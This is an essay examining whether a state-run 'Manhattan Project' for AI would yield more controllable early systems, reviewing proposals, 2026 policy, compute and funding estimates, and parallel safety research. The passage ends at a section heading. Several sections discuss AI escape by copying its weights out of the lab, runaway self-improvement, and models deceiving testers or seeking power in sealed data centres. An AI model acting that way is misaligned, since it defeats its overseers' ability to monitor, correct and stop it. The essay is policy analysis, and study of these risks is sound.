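# Would a Manhattan-style state AI project produce more controllable early systems?

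## What the argument claims and who has proposed such a project

A Manhattan-style AI project is a state-led crash programme to build highly capable artificial intelligence, with very large funding, central direction and secrecy. The name comes from the Manhattan Project, which The Washington Times (2024) described as the secret wartime crash project to develop the first nuclear bomb. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and gathered physicists, engineers and construction crews at purpose-built sites, including the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and within a month the United States had dropped two on Japan. Private firms did much of the work under contract. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium.

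As of early December 2026, the United States had no Manhattan-style AI project. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models in competition with one another. Some people think the first highly capable systems would be easier to control if a state project built them instead. This is not obvious for a crash programme, and the argument rests on several separate claims.

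A system is controllable if its operators can see what it does, correct it, and stop it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Operators might keep a badly aligned system under control for a while with good monitoring and locked-down hardware, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even if nobody could stop it. The argument mainly concerns control, though it includes alignment research among the things a state project would pay for.

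Operators can lose control of an AI system through self-improvement, in which the system does the research or engineering that makes it, or its successor, more capable. If each gain makes the next one easier, a system could quickly go from a level its operators understand to one they do not. Operators can also lose control through escape, in which a system acts or runs outside the limits they set and they cannot readily stop it. For instance, it might copy its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the laboratory. The argument covers only early systems, meaning the first ones able to do most of the work of AI research, and not later ones that far exceed humans.

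### The argument step by step

1. A state project would have far more resources than any private developer: money, people and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.
2. It would spend part of them on safety research done at the same time as capability work.
3. More resources raise the level of ability a system needs before it can improve itself.
4. More resources also raise the level of ability it needs before it can escape.
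5. So the project's early systems would be more controllable than those of competing private developers.

Most people who have written about such a project rely on only one or two of these steps. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a post that was online by April 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, may be the earliest text to join all five. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) The post makes the whole argument in one sentence. It claims that a Manhattan-style effort makes "a relatively weak, controllable AI even more likely", because the project can research safety protocols in parallel with the main development and puts far more hardware and brainpower into the AI than a smaller project would. The AI would therefore have to be more capable before it could both improve itself explosively and break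 the security around it.

Much of the post's optimism would also apply to a private project. The writer argues that an AI can improve itself without limit only if it can change its own code, has access to time, data and hardware, and is intelligent enough to find changes that work. Operators can directly restrict its access to the code and the resources. Its intelligence would probably be limited at first, because early prototypes of any technology tend to be slow and fragile. The writer expected the first AGI to be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity", meaning closer to the first nuclear reactor, which produced hardly any power, than to the first bomb test. People would then have several years to experiment on weak systems and learn to handle stronger ones. A prototype in a private laboratory would be weak for the same reasons, so a state project would only add to an existing margin of safety.

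The scenario that opens the post is also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. In 2040, two American agencies and the European Research Council announce a programme to create a superhuman intelligence within three years. They call safety a critical element, but the project relies on conventional computer security because the more rigorous approach, proving that a design is safe, would take too long.

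Parts of the numbered version are reconstruction and go beyond the post. The writer held that a project *can* research safety in parallel, but step 2 requires that it does. The writer also compared the state project with "a smaller project", at a time when AGI looked unlikely to come from a basement, a small national laboratory or a top corporate laboratory. Step 5 compares the state with several large, rich companies that are already well on the way to AGI, which makes the state's advantage harder to show.

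The post also presents steps 3 and 4 with a "therefore" and doesn't explain the mechanism behind them. One plausible reading is that when thousands of people with a great deal of compute are already improving a system, the system's own help adds little until it can do the work of many of them. Money likewise buys more monitoring, more testers and stronger defences. The replies give this reading some support. A commenter argued that people and software working together already far exceed any individual, so a takeoff would start earlier and run slower, and the post's writer agreed that this gave "a major margin of safety".

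Some steps of the argument can hold even if others fail. If the state spent nothing extra on safety, steps 3 and 4 could still hold, and if those failed, a well-funded safety programme could still produce better-controlled systems. But no step establishes how capable the early system would be. The same funding that raises the level of capability a system would need to evade control also makes the system more capable, so steps 3 and 4 support the conclusion only if that level rises faster than the system's capability.

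### Three designs for a state project

Whether step 1 is true depends a good deal on what the state does with the companies that already exist.

A state project could replace the companies' own projects, so that all frontier training in the country, or in a bloc of allied countries, took place in one centralised project. This is roughly what people calling for nationalisation in 2026 had in mind. This design gives step 1 its best chance, because one organisation would hold the staff and compute now divided between several companies. Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, pointed out that rival projects have an incentive to develop capabilities before their competitors do, perhaps strong enough to make them neglect safety, and that centralising would leave fewer rivals. Another reason people give for centralising is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI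 Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government assistance. But a government can assist projects without owning them, and Forethought allowed that the US government could provide security to several projects as well as to one.

The state could instead set up a public laboratory to compete with the companies. This design supports the argument least. The laboratory would have to recruit from the same small pool of researchers and buy chips from the same suppliers, and it would add another competitor to the race. A less careful company might still build the first early system, in which case Step 5 could be true of the state's own systems but make little difference.

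Alternatively, the state could direct the companies under contract, setting the goals, paying for the work and imposing conditions on how they do it. The original Manhattan Project relied heavily on this arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, by Samuel Hammond, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The project would compel participating companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research and to train and test risky models in secure facilities cut off from outside networks. How much this adds to step 1 depends on the contract, including whether public money supplements or replaces what the companies already spend, and whether the contractors pool their researchers or keep competing.

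Neither the LessWrong post nor the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" specifies which of these designs is meant, which is one reason people who agree on the phrase can want quite different things.

### Proposals up to 2024

Interest in such a project did not always come from a concern with control. Levin and Maas (2020) argued that the remaining route to AGI might become clear enough for a Manhattan-like effort to shorten it greatly, and warned that states which noticed this could suddenly turn against openness and international cooperation. Another forum post, *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, sketched a project with dozens of leading scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It would begin only once scientists and decision-makers recognised that some laboratory would soon build AGI and that the result would probably be a catastrophe without a deliberate effort.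 The writer was careful not to claim that this was likely or even desirable.

Hammond's proposal, made when GPT-4 was the main focus of attention, centred on safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later offered more of a forecast than a proposal. He predicted that the national security state would take over AI research and the major data centres in a race against China. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts many of his premises about the growth of AI but disputes that a state takeover follows from them.

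On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and can outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. That goal is somewhat more advanced than an early system.

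The Commission's stated aim was to race China. According to The Washington Times, it wanted capabilities that would surpass anything China had created. The aim as worded doesn't address whether anyone could correct or stop the resulting systems, so the recommendation is poor support for the claim that a state project would be more controllable. It does show that a body with influence in Congress was willing to ask for the money. In the LessWrong post's version, a large budget provides a margin of safety, while the Commission wanted it to put the country ahead of its nearest rival. Those running the project could use that lead to be more cautious if they chose to slow down, but a programme founded to race gives them little encouragement to do so.

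### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, as quoted by TRT World, describes it as a "coordinated national effort" to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy leads the work and is building the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to scientific datasets, AI models and AI agents. The White House, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), put federal commitments at more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies. By then, the Department of Energy had selected 278 research projects.

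The White House listed 18 challenges for the mission. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, running the electricity grid better, designing weapons components faster and tracing nuclear material to its source. Some of the challenges involve training models, such as foundation models for transport infrastructure or models that detect disease in veterans' health records. None of them is to train the most capable general model in the world, which is what a frontier developer does.

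The Genesis Mission's budget is smaller than the headline suggests. The early awards were $320 million for the platform and about $294 million for research teams, and the Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of this came from the Department of Energy's regular annual appropriations. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $7.1 billion for the department's Office of Science, which funds Genesis and other work. FedScoop calculated that this was 13% below the previous year's appropriation. Both chambers of Congress rejected a separate request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November allowed roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, said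 "We are limited by funding", a problem that General Groves, who ran the original project for the Army, had much less.

Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, put the combined capacity of the Department of Energy's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, with a power draw of about 230 megawatts. One zettaFLOP is a thousand billion billion calculations a second, counted here in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI work. This capacity is spread across many machines rather than concentrated in one training cluster. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) shows systems at several national computing centres and lists the newer ones, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, as partnerships with AMD or with Oracle and Nvidia.

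Private companies also supply much else. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including cloud computing and access to their foundation models, and by November industry commitments had reached $2.5 billion. The government is a customer and partner of the frontier developers here. It does not replace them or compete with them at the frontier, and the conditions it sets for scientific projects do not govern how the developers train their own models.

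On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It is a task force and will not function as an AI research laboratory, Financial Express reported in *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. If the count began with the announcement, the report would be due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the Force is also to review how the government hears about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to suggest better responses under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

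The Force could in principle recommend a state project, and the reasoning its head, Clayton, gave in public would fit one. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers, according to an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His reasoning resembles the Commission's case more than the LessWrong post's, but it adds a claim about safety.

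The actions of the administration's AI task force so far point towards supervision of private developers. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories of a voluntary September accord under which the companies police themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programmes continue unchanged.

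### The nuclear analogy

Officials had compared AI to the atomic bomb well before this. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites his remark and the Commission's recommendation as examples of a habit of comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which she argues is misdirecting AI policy. In her view, this comparison has prevailed over dozens of other analogies for AI, and people have given too little thought to three parts of it: who holds command, what safety means in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of a crash programme.

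One difference she stresses is that a nuclear weapon kills directly when a leader launches it, while much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse a model that a company has already released. She quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such an "improvable" technology. The point also bears on steps 3 and 4. A bomb cannot help design the next bomb or copy itself out of the laboratory, so the Manhattan Project's success is no evidence that a large state programme could contain a system that might do both.

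Gibbons does find the analogy useful for thinking about the concentration of power. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and some members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit it. She sees a similar danger in letting the head of an AI company decide alone when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A centralised state project would take those decisions away from company heads, but it could leave the president making all of them alone.

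## How much larger the project's resources would be

The first step of the argument is that a state project would have far more money, people and compute than any private developer. In 2020 this would have been hard to dispute. By late 2026 a handful of companies were spending several times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did, so most of a state's remaining advantage has to come from something other than its budget.

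### The 2020 benchmark

Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* uses the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as benchmarks for scale. Each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The paper draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five fiscal years and that of Apollo at $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars.

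Scientific projects without that kind of urgency cost much less. Levin and Maas put the cost of building the Large Hadron Collider at about $475 million a year, and that of ITER, an international fusion reactor, at just under $2 billion a year. They expected governments to pay more for AGI because of its military and political value. For comparison, the F-35 fighter was projected to cost the United States around $16 billion a year for 60 years.

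Under one rough definition, a Manhattan-level AI project would have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. This would put it "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and within reach of only a few of the richest states. A state could run such a project without a remote laboratory by secretly supporting private companies and spreading the work over many places, as long as it provided massive funding and treated the work as strategically urgent.

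In 2020, a state willing to spend $80 billion a year could easily have outspent every existing AI project by a factor of ten. No AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and the compute to train GPT-3, then the leading language model, cost an estimated $12 million.

### When money can buy progress

A large budget helps only if people know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had devoted 40% of its GDP to military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet divided the problem into pieces, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosives, that engineers could work on separately. Levin and Maas say the problem had too little "surface area", their term for how far a research problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once.

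Once the surface area is large enough, a field is on what they call the "runway", meaning that the key theoretical breakthroughs have happened and a massively funded engineering effort could finish within several years what would otherwise take a decade or more. They thought AI was probably still approaching the runway in 2020, but said it might already be there if adding compute and data to existing methods was enough to reach AGI. They also thought a runway might never appear, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly make AGI possible with existing hardware, in which case a giant budget would make little difference.

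They proposed six signs that the surface area is growing:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems that would add up to AGI if people solved them all.
- They can estimate how performance improves with more compute, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on new theoretical ideas.
- There are several ways round each likely bottleneck, and teams can try them in parallel.
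- Experiments give results quickly, so teams can correct their mistakes.
- The best-informed people act as if money would help. For example, a laboratory suddenly seeks vastly more funding, or a government turns nationalistic about AI research.

Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, thought AI was nowhere near the stage physics had reached when the Manhattan Project started. By then the hard science was done, after about half a century of work on atomic and nuclear physics. The remaining problems were difficult but clear: separating enough uranium-235, making enough plutonium, and getting the plutonium to detonate properly. After the Trinity test, everyone on the project knew it had worked. AI researchers, by contrast, did not understand the principles behind intelligence and could not agree on how to recognise AGI, so Martin and Halina considered a crash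 programme in AI a much riskier investment.

This objection, made in 2019, was stronger then than it is now. Developers have since made their models far more capable, largely by adding compute and data, without first settling what intelligence is. The lack of an agreed end point is still a problem, but less so for early systems than for AGI in general, because people can at least check whether a system does most of the work of AI research.

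Companies' behaviour has also changed. Levin and Maas treated the absence of multibillion-dollar budgets as evidence that nobody well informed saw a runway. By the same reasoning, the budgets of 2026 are evidence that many well-informed people now do. This evidence is imperfect because companies also build data centres to serve paying customers. But if AI is on the runway, private developers are already moving quickly along it, so a state project could save less time.

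### Private spending in 2026

Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series, lists US GDP at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so 0.4% of GDP is about $132 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later revised growth for the quarter upwards, which would add only about $0.2 billion to that amount.

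In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected the capital spending plans of the four largest data-centre builders at the end of October. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

| Annual spending | Amount | Share of 2026 US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan or Apollo peak share, at 2026 GDP | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta, 2026 plan | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
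| Microsoft, 2026 plan | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 plan | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

Together the four companies plan to spend about five and a half times the Manhattan share, and Meta, the smallest spender, slightly exceeds that share by itself. In the first nine months of the year the four spent over $515 billion, while The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts the whole cost of Apollo up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Martin and Halina valued the entire Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2019 money and thought AI might attract that scale of investment worldwide over several decades, but the four companies now spend that much in roughly two weeks.

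So the 2020 premise that such sums are beyond private means no longer holds. The accompanying definition has also become very hard to meet. A project ten times the size of Alphabet's spending would cost about $2 trillion a year, or 6% of GDP, and one a hundred times the size would take most of the economy.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the state, however, because much of the companies' spending pays for data centres that serve customers, and Amazon's also covers warehouses. A state project could put its whole budget into developing one line of models. Suppose only a tenth of Alphabet's spending, $20 billion, went into frontier development. A state budget of $132 billion would then be six to seven times as large. That is a real advantage, but it comes from concentrating the money and is still below Levin and Maas's range.

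A state might also be able to keep paying for longer than the companies, because it could still borrow if investors stopped funding them. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies it covers lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results, and can no longer fund their capital spending from their earnings. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta $95 billion.

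For now, though, private plans are still growing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres. The 2027 figure is about twice the Manhattan share.

### What merging the developers would add

The state's largest advantage may be that it can pool the compute developers already have, which requires no new money. Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, and the state merges them. The merged project would have 100 units, 2.5 times as many as the largest developer had. It could use all of them to train one model, or use 40 to match that developer's effort and have 60 left for other work, including safety research.

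In general, the gain from pooling all developers' compute is one divided by the leader's share. If the leader holds a quarter of the compute, the merged project is four times as large as the leader, and if it holds half, twice as large. A tenfold gain would require that no developer held more than 10%. In the example above, the state would have to quadruple the total stock of compute after the merger to achieve a tenfold gain. If it merged only the top two developers, the project would be 1.75 times the size of the leader and would still have two rivals.

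Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, made a fuller estimate for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They considered a project, started by the US government, that pools private compute and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They concluded that it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is around 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times the one behind GPT-4. It would put training compute about two years ahead of its existing trend.

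They reached this figure from two directions. The simpler calculation starts with $244 billion a year for three years. Hardware takes 80% of the money, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. The project then uses all the chips for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed, with a doubling for lower-precision arithmetic:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

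The other calculation projects Nvidia's sales of AI chips to American buyers and assumes that the project gets nearly all of those chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days.

The budget in the first calculation is generous. Berg and Ho took it from NASA's peak, which they put at 0.8% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4%. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so by the Service's figures the whole agency's share would be only about 0.6%.

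More importantly, the two calculations roughly agree. American companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as the state would. They have in fact moved faster, and the four largest spenders plan to spend about $732 billion in 2026 alone, which equals three years at $244 billion a year. Most of the project's advantage would therefore come from using everyone's chips for one model. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute and bring scaling forward by about a year. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch had examined in earlier work, the 2.5-fold gain in the example equals about eight months of growth.

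The gain from merging the developers may also shrink the longer a state waits. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of forecasts from 2025, projects that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute will grow by half every year. If that is right, and the American share of world compute stays the same, a gain of 4 to 5 times in mid-2025 would fall to about 3 times a year later and about 2 times the year after that.

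Some of the delays in training large models are also hard to remove with money. Before a very large training run, developers run smaller experiments to find out what might go wrong, and these take time. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. They also set aside the effect of the state's own demand on chip prices. They warn that a war over Taiwan might cut off the chip supply just when a government was most eager for such a project.

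### Power, chips and secure sites

Electricity is a more promising area for a state. Berg and Ho calculated that their training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts and about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. They thought the government could avoid this delay by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first and direct supplies. It could claim some of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027, or take power from plants near existing data-centre projects. Supplying the extra power needed at the Abilene site would use around 2% of Texas's generating capacity.

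A government could also speed up permits and override local objections, which a company cannot do. But a private developer with enough money can still build its own gas plant, so the government's advantage is mainly that it could get electricity months or years sooner.

The state could also give the project priority access to chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to MeriTalk, the Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the defence supply system, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Priority orders would redirect chips to the project, but they wouldn't increase the supply until manufacturers expanded,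 and public money that goes to the same cloud companies and chipmakers may partly raise prices. The project would therefore grow relative to its domestic rivals, but the national stock of compute would grow much less.

A state can provide secure sites and cleared staff more easily than a company can. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, and gives this as a reason for the government to get more involved. Even if that is wrong, a government already has guarded facilities, counterintelligence officers and a system for vetting people, and a company would need years to build equivalents.

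### Researchers

People would be the hardest resource for a state to multiply. Levin and Maas point out that hiring twice as many researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. There also may not be twice as many to hire. Sebastien Laye observes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A government could train more people, but probably not before the first early systems arrive.

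Merging the developers would bring existing researchers together if they all agreed to come, which Martin and Halina doubt. In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war then let the government conscript almost everyone with relevant skills into the bomb project. AI researchers work for competing businesses with very different incentives. A modern state would have "neither the clout nor expectation of compliance" to gather them in one place, and many advocates of AI development would be aghast if it tried.

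This is an argument from history, and Martin and Halina offer no survey of what researchers would do. To estimate how much refusal a merged project could tolerate, suppose that the four developers' researchers are divided in the same proportions as their compute. If everyone at the largest developer joins but only half of the others do, the project has 70 units of staff, 1.75 times the leader's 40. If 60% of all the researchers refuse, it has 40, the same as the leader before the merger. Any further losses would leave it with more compute than any previous developer but fewer researchers than the leader had.

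Security rules would further shrink the pool of researchers the project could hire. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. Applying that rule strictly would exclude the kind of recent immigrants the Manhattan Project depended on heavily.

Forecasters have been sceptical too. Laye describes a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. The participants saw advantages in government funding and coordination, but doubted that a state could directly manage a large AI project because the talent is so specialised and private companies are so entrenched. Laye concluded that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible, and preferred a partnership in which the government sets goals, coordinates compute and helps with security.

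Contracting the work to companies would avoid much of the staffing problem, since researchers could stay with their current employers, as DuPont's engineers did. But the companies might keep their best people and ideas to themselves, and the project would then lose part of the gain from pooling. The staff shortage would also ease once AI systems could do much of the research, because the project could then use compute in place of some of the missing people.

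### Which resources really grow

A centralised project would clearly control more compute than the leading developer, probably 2 to 5 times as much. It could also gain more electricity and secure sites, within months to a few years. Its research staff might be larger by a similar factor, but by less after accounting for people who refuse to join or fail security clearance. Funding would be more concentrated and perhaps more dependable, but not necessarily larger.

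A public laboratory competing with the companies would get very little of this resource advantage. Even with a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's, it would spend slightly less than Meta.

How much larger the project's resources would be also depends on the comparison. A merged project would have more resources than any one of the developers it replaces, but at first no more than all of them combined. Pooling could raise the level of ability a system needs to improve itself if that level depends on the resources of the system's own developer. If it depends on the resources of the whole field, pooling alone would have almost no effect, and only additional chips, power and people would make a difference.

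## How safety research could run alongside capability work

The second step of the argument is that a state project would spend part of its resources on safety research while it built more capable models, since more money alone would not make its systems safer. Assuming for now that a government would be willing to do this, the benefit would depend on what safety research the money could buy and how quickly that research could progress compared with capability work.

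### What the money would buy

The project could reserve compute for safety experiments that won't make money. Researchers might train a model to lie and test whether their methods detect the lying, or train the same model many times with small changes to find out which change causes a fault. A company can do this too, but the experiments take chips away from its products and its next model. Hammond (2023), in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, called the lack of opportunities for this kind of research "a classic public goods problem". Private laboratories hesitate to spend millions of dollars on models with no commercial purpose, but a government project wouldn't have to earn a return for shareholders.

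A rich project could also try several approaches at once without knowing which will work. The original Manhattan Project did this with bomb material, using more than one method to separate uranium and building reactors to make plutonium. In AI, one team could try to read a model's internal workings (interpretability), another could look for ways to supervise models that are better than people at a task, and a third could design controls that hold even if a model tries to get round them. The British government already funds a small version of this through its Alignment Project, which had £27 million in February 2026 and gave its first grants to 60 projects in 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Those grants averaged at most £450,000 per project.

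Safety teams would benefit from working on models before release. A serious fault may first appear in the most capable model, and by the time outsiders can study it, the developer may be well into training the next one. A state project could give its safety team the weights, the training data and copies saved partway through training. Private developers have started to move in this direction. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

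The project could also require the current model to pass safety tests before each increase in scale. Before a training run with, say, four times as much compute, the safety team would test whether the current model can deceive its testers, break into other computers or do AI research unaided. If it could do any of these and the team had no working safeguard, the project would delay the larger run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a similar rule in law, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

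Extra money pays for safety tests, but it doesn't make developers act on the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached a red line. Some made their pledges conditional on competitors' actions.

### Hammond's proposal

Hammond put most of these ideas into a single plan in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The version he wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation combines compulsory joint safety research with government-owned, air-gapped data centres (ones with no outside connection), and gives the project three further functions:

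- It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.
- It would let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models.
- It would run a cloud platform where the government could train models for its own use.

Hammond sorted research into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could freely do green work, which uses or extends existing models and covers nearly all products. Orange work involved models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, and companies doing it would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their model weights private. Red work involved training runs so large that the government would allow them only in its own secure data centres. Compute could mark the boundaries between tiers, but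 Hammond expected that regulators might have to lower the thresholds as training became more efficient.

Hammond wanted the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that researchers had reason to think were dangerous. A given model gets cheaper to train over time, so one that only a government can justify today may be an ordinary product in a few years. If researchers saw such a model deceive people or seek power inside a sealed data centre, they would have those years to look for a remedy. Hammond also wanted the project to adopt alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to train some models to be bad on purpose, which Hammond considered too risky for a private company.

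Hammond suggested a budget of several billion dollars. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so that budget would have paid for a run at least ten times as expensive. The largest companies now spend so much that a few billion dollars would no longer let a state fund a larger run than those companies find economical.

The more durable part of the plan concerns models that nobody would want to sell, such as one that is easier to understand but performs worse. Hammond observed in the Foundation for American Innovation piece that companies weren't racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such models. To show how far interpretability had to go, he noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. Hammond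 thought much of this research needed a lot of human labour, and he imagined some of the data centres as a kind of jobs programme for it.

Part of his coordination function now exists without a state project. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Antitrust law may hinder this cooperation. The Center for AI Safety reported that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. A government that directed the companies could presumably protect them from such lawsuits.

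Hammond admitted that his very large training runs might jump straight to superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions. If alignment is as hard as the most pessimistic people believe, he reasoned, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will provide solid grounds for shutting AI development down. But if alignment is hard yet possible with more time, a big jump could cause a disaster that several smaller steps would have avoided. A big jump also conflicts with one of the main reasons for expecting control, which is that early systems will be weak enough to experiment on.

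### A crash effort that starts late

Hammond wanted the government to start its project while models were still fairly weak. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a project that would start only when some laboratory is months or a few years from AGI. Its writer worked backwards from there to ask what earlier research would have to provide.

One requirement is a shared view of the danger. Without it, the writer thought, few leading AI scientists would be motivated to work on the problem, and even very large sums would not be enough because recruits would disagree about what the problem was. The project would also need a rough plan for building an aligned system, with a limited set of theories and tools that a big team could quickly develop and scale up. The writer doubted that alignment research was on course to produce one. Conceptual work is hard to divide among many people, and the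 writer doubted that even 40 highly motivated, well-funded top scientists could solve the problem in a few years.

The bomb's designers could estimate how long their work would take, as a commenter explained in the replies. For a uranium bomb, the two main unknowns were how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast a plant could separate it. Dividing the amount by the rate gave the time. Early estimates of the amount differed by a factor of ten, so the work could have taken anywhere from one year to ten. Once experiments had settled the amount, the estimate was about three years with the existing separation method. No one can make a similar calculation for alignment, because no one knows how much work is left or how to measure the rate of progress.

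Even with its funding, the Manhattan Project missed some shortcuts. The commenter thought a better centrifuge could have produced the bomb about a year sooner, and that the project lacked a clever design rather than an advanced material. A government that waits for the danger to become obvious would therefore be funding alignment research at a bad time. The ideas that a late crash effort needs would have to come from smaller, earlier research, which is also much cheaper.

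### How far safety research can be divided

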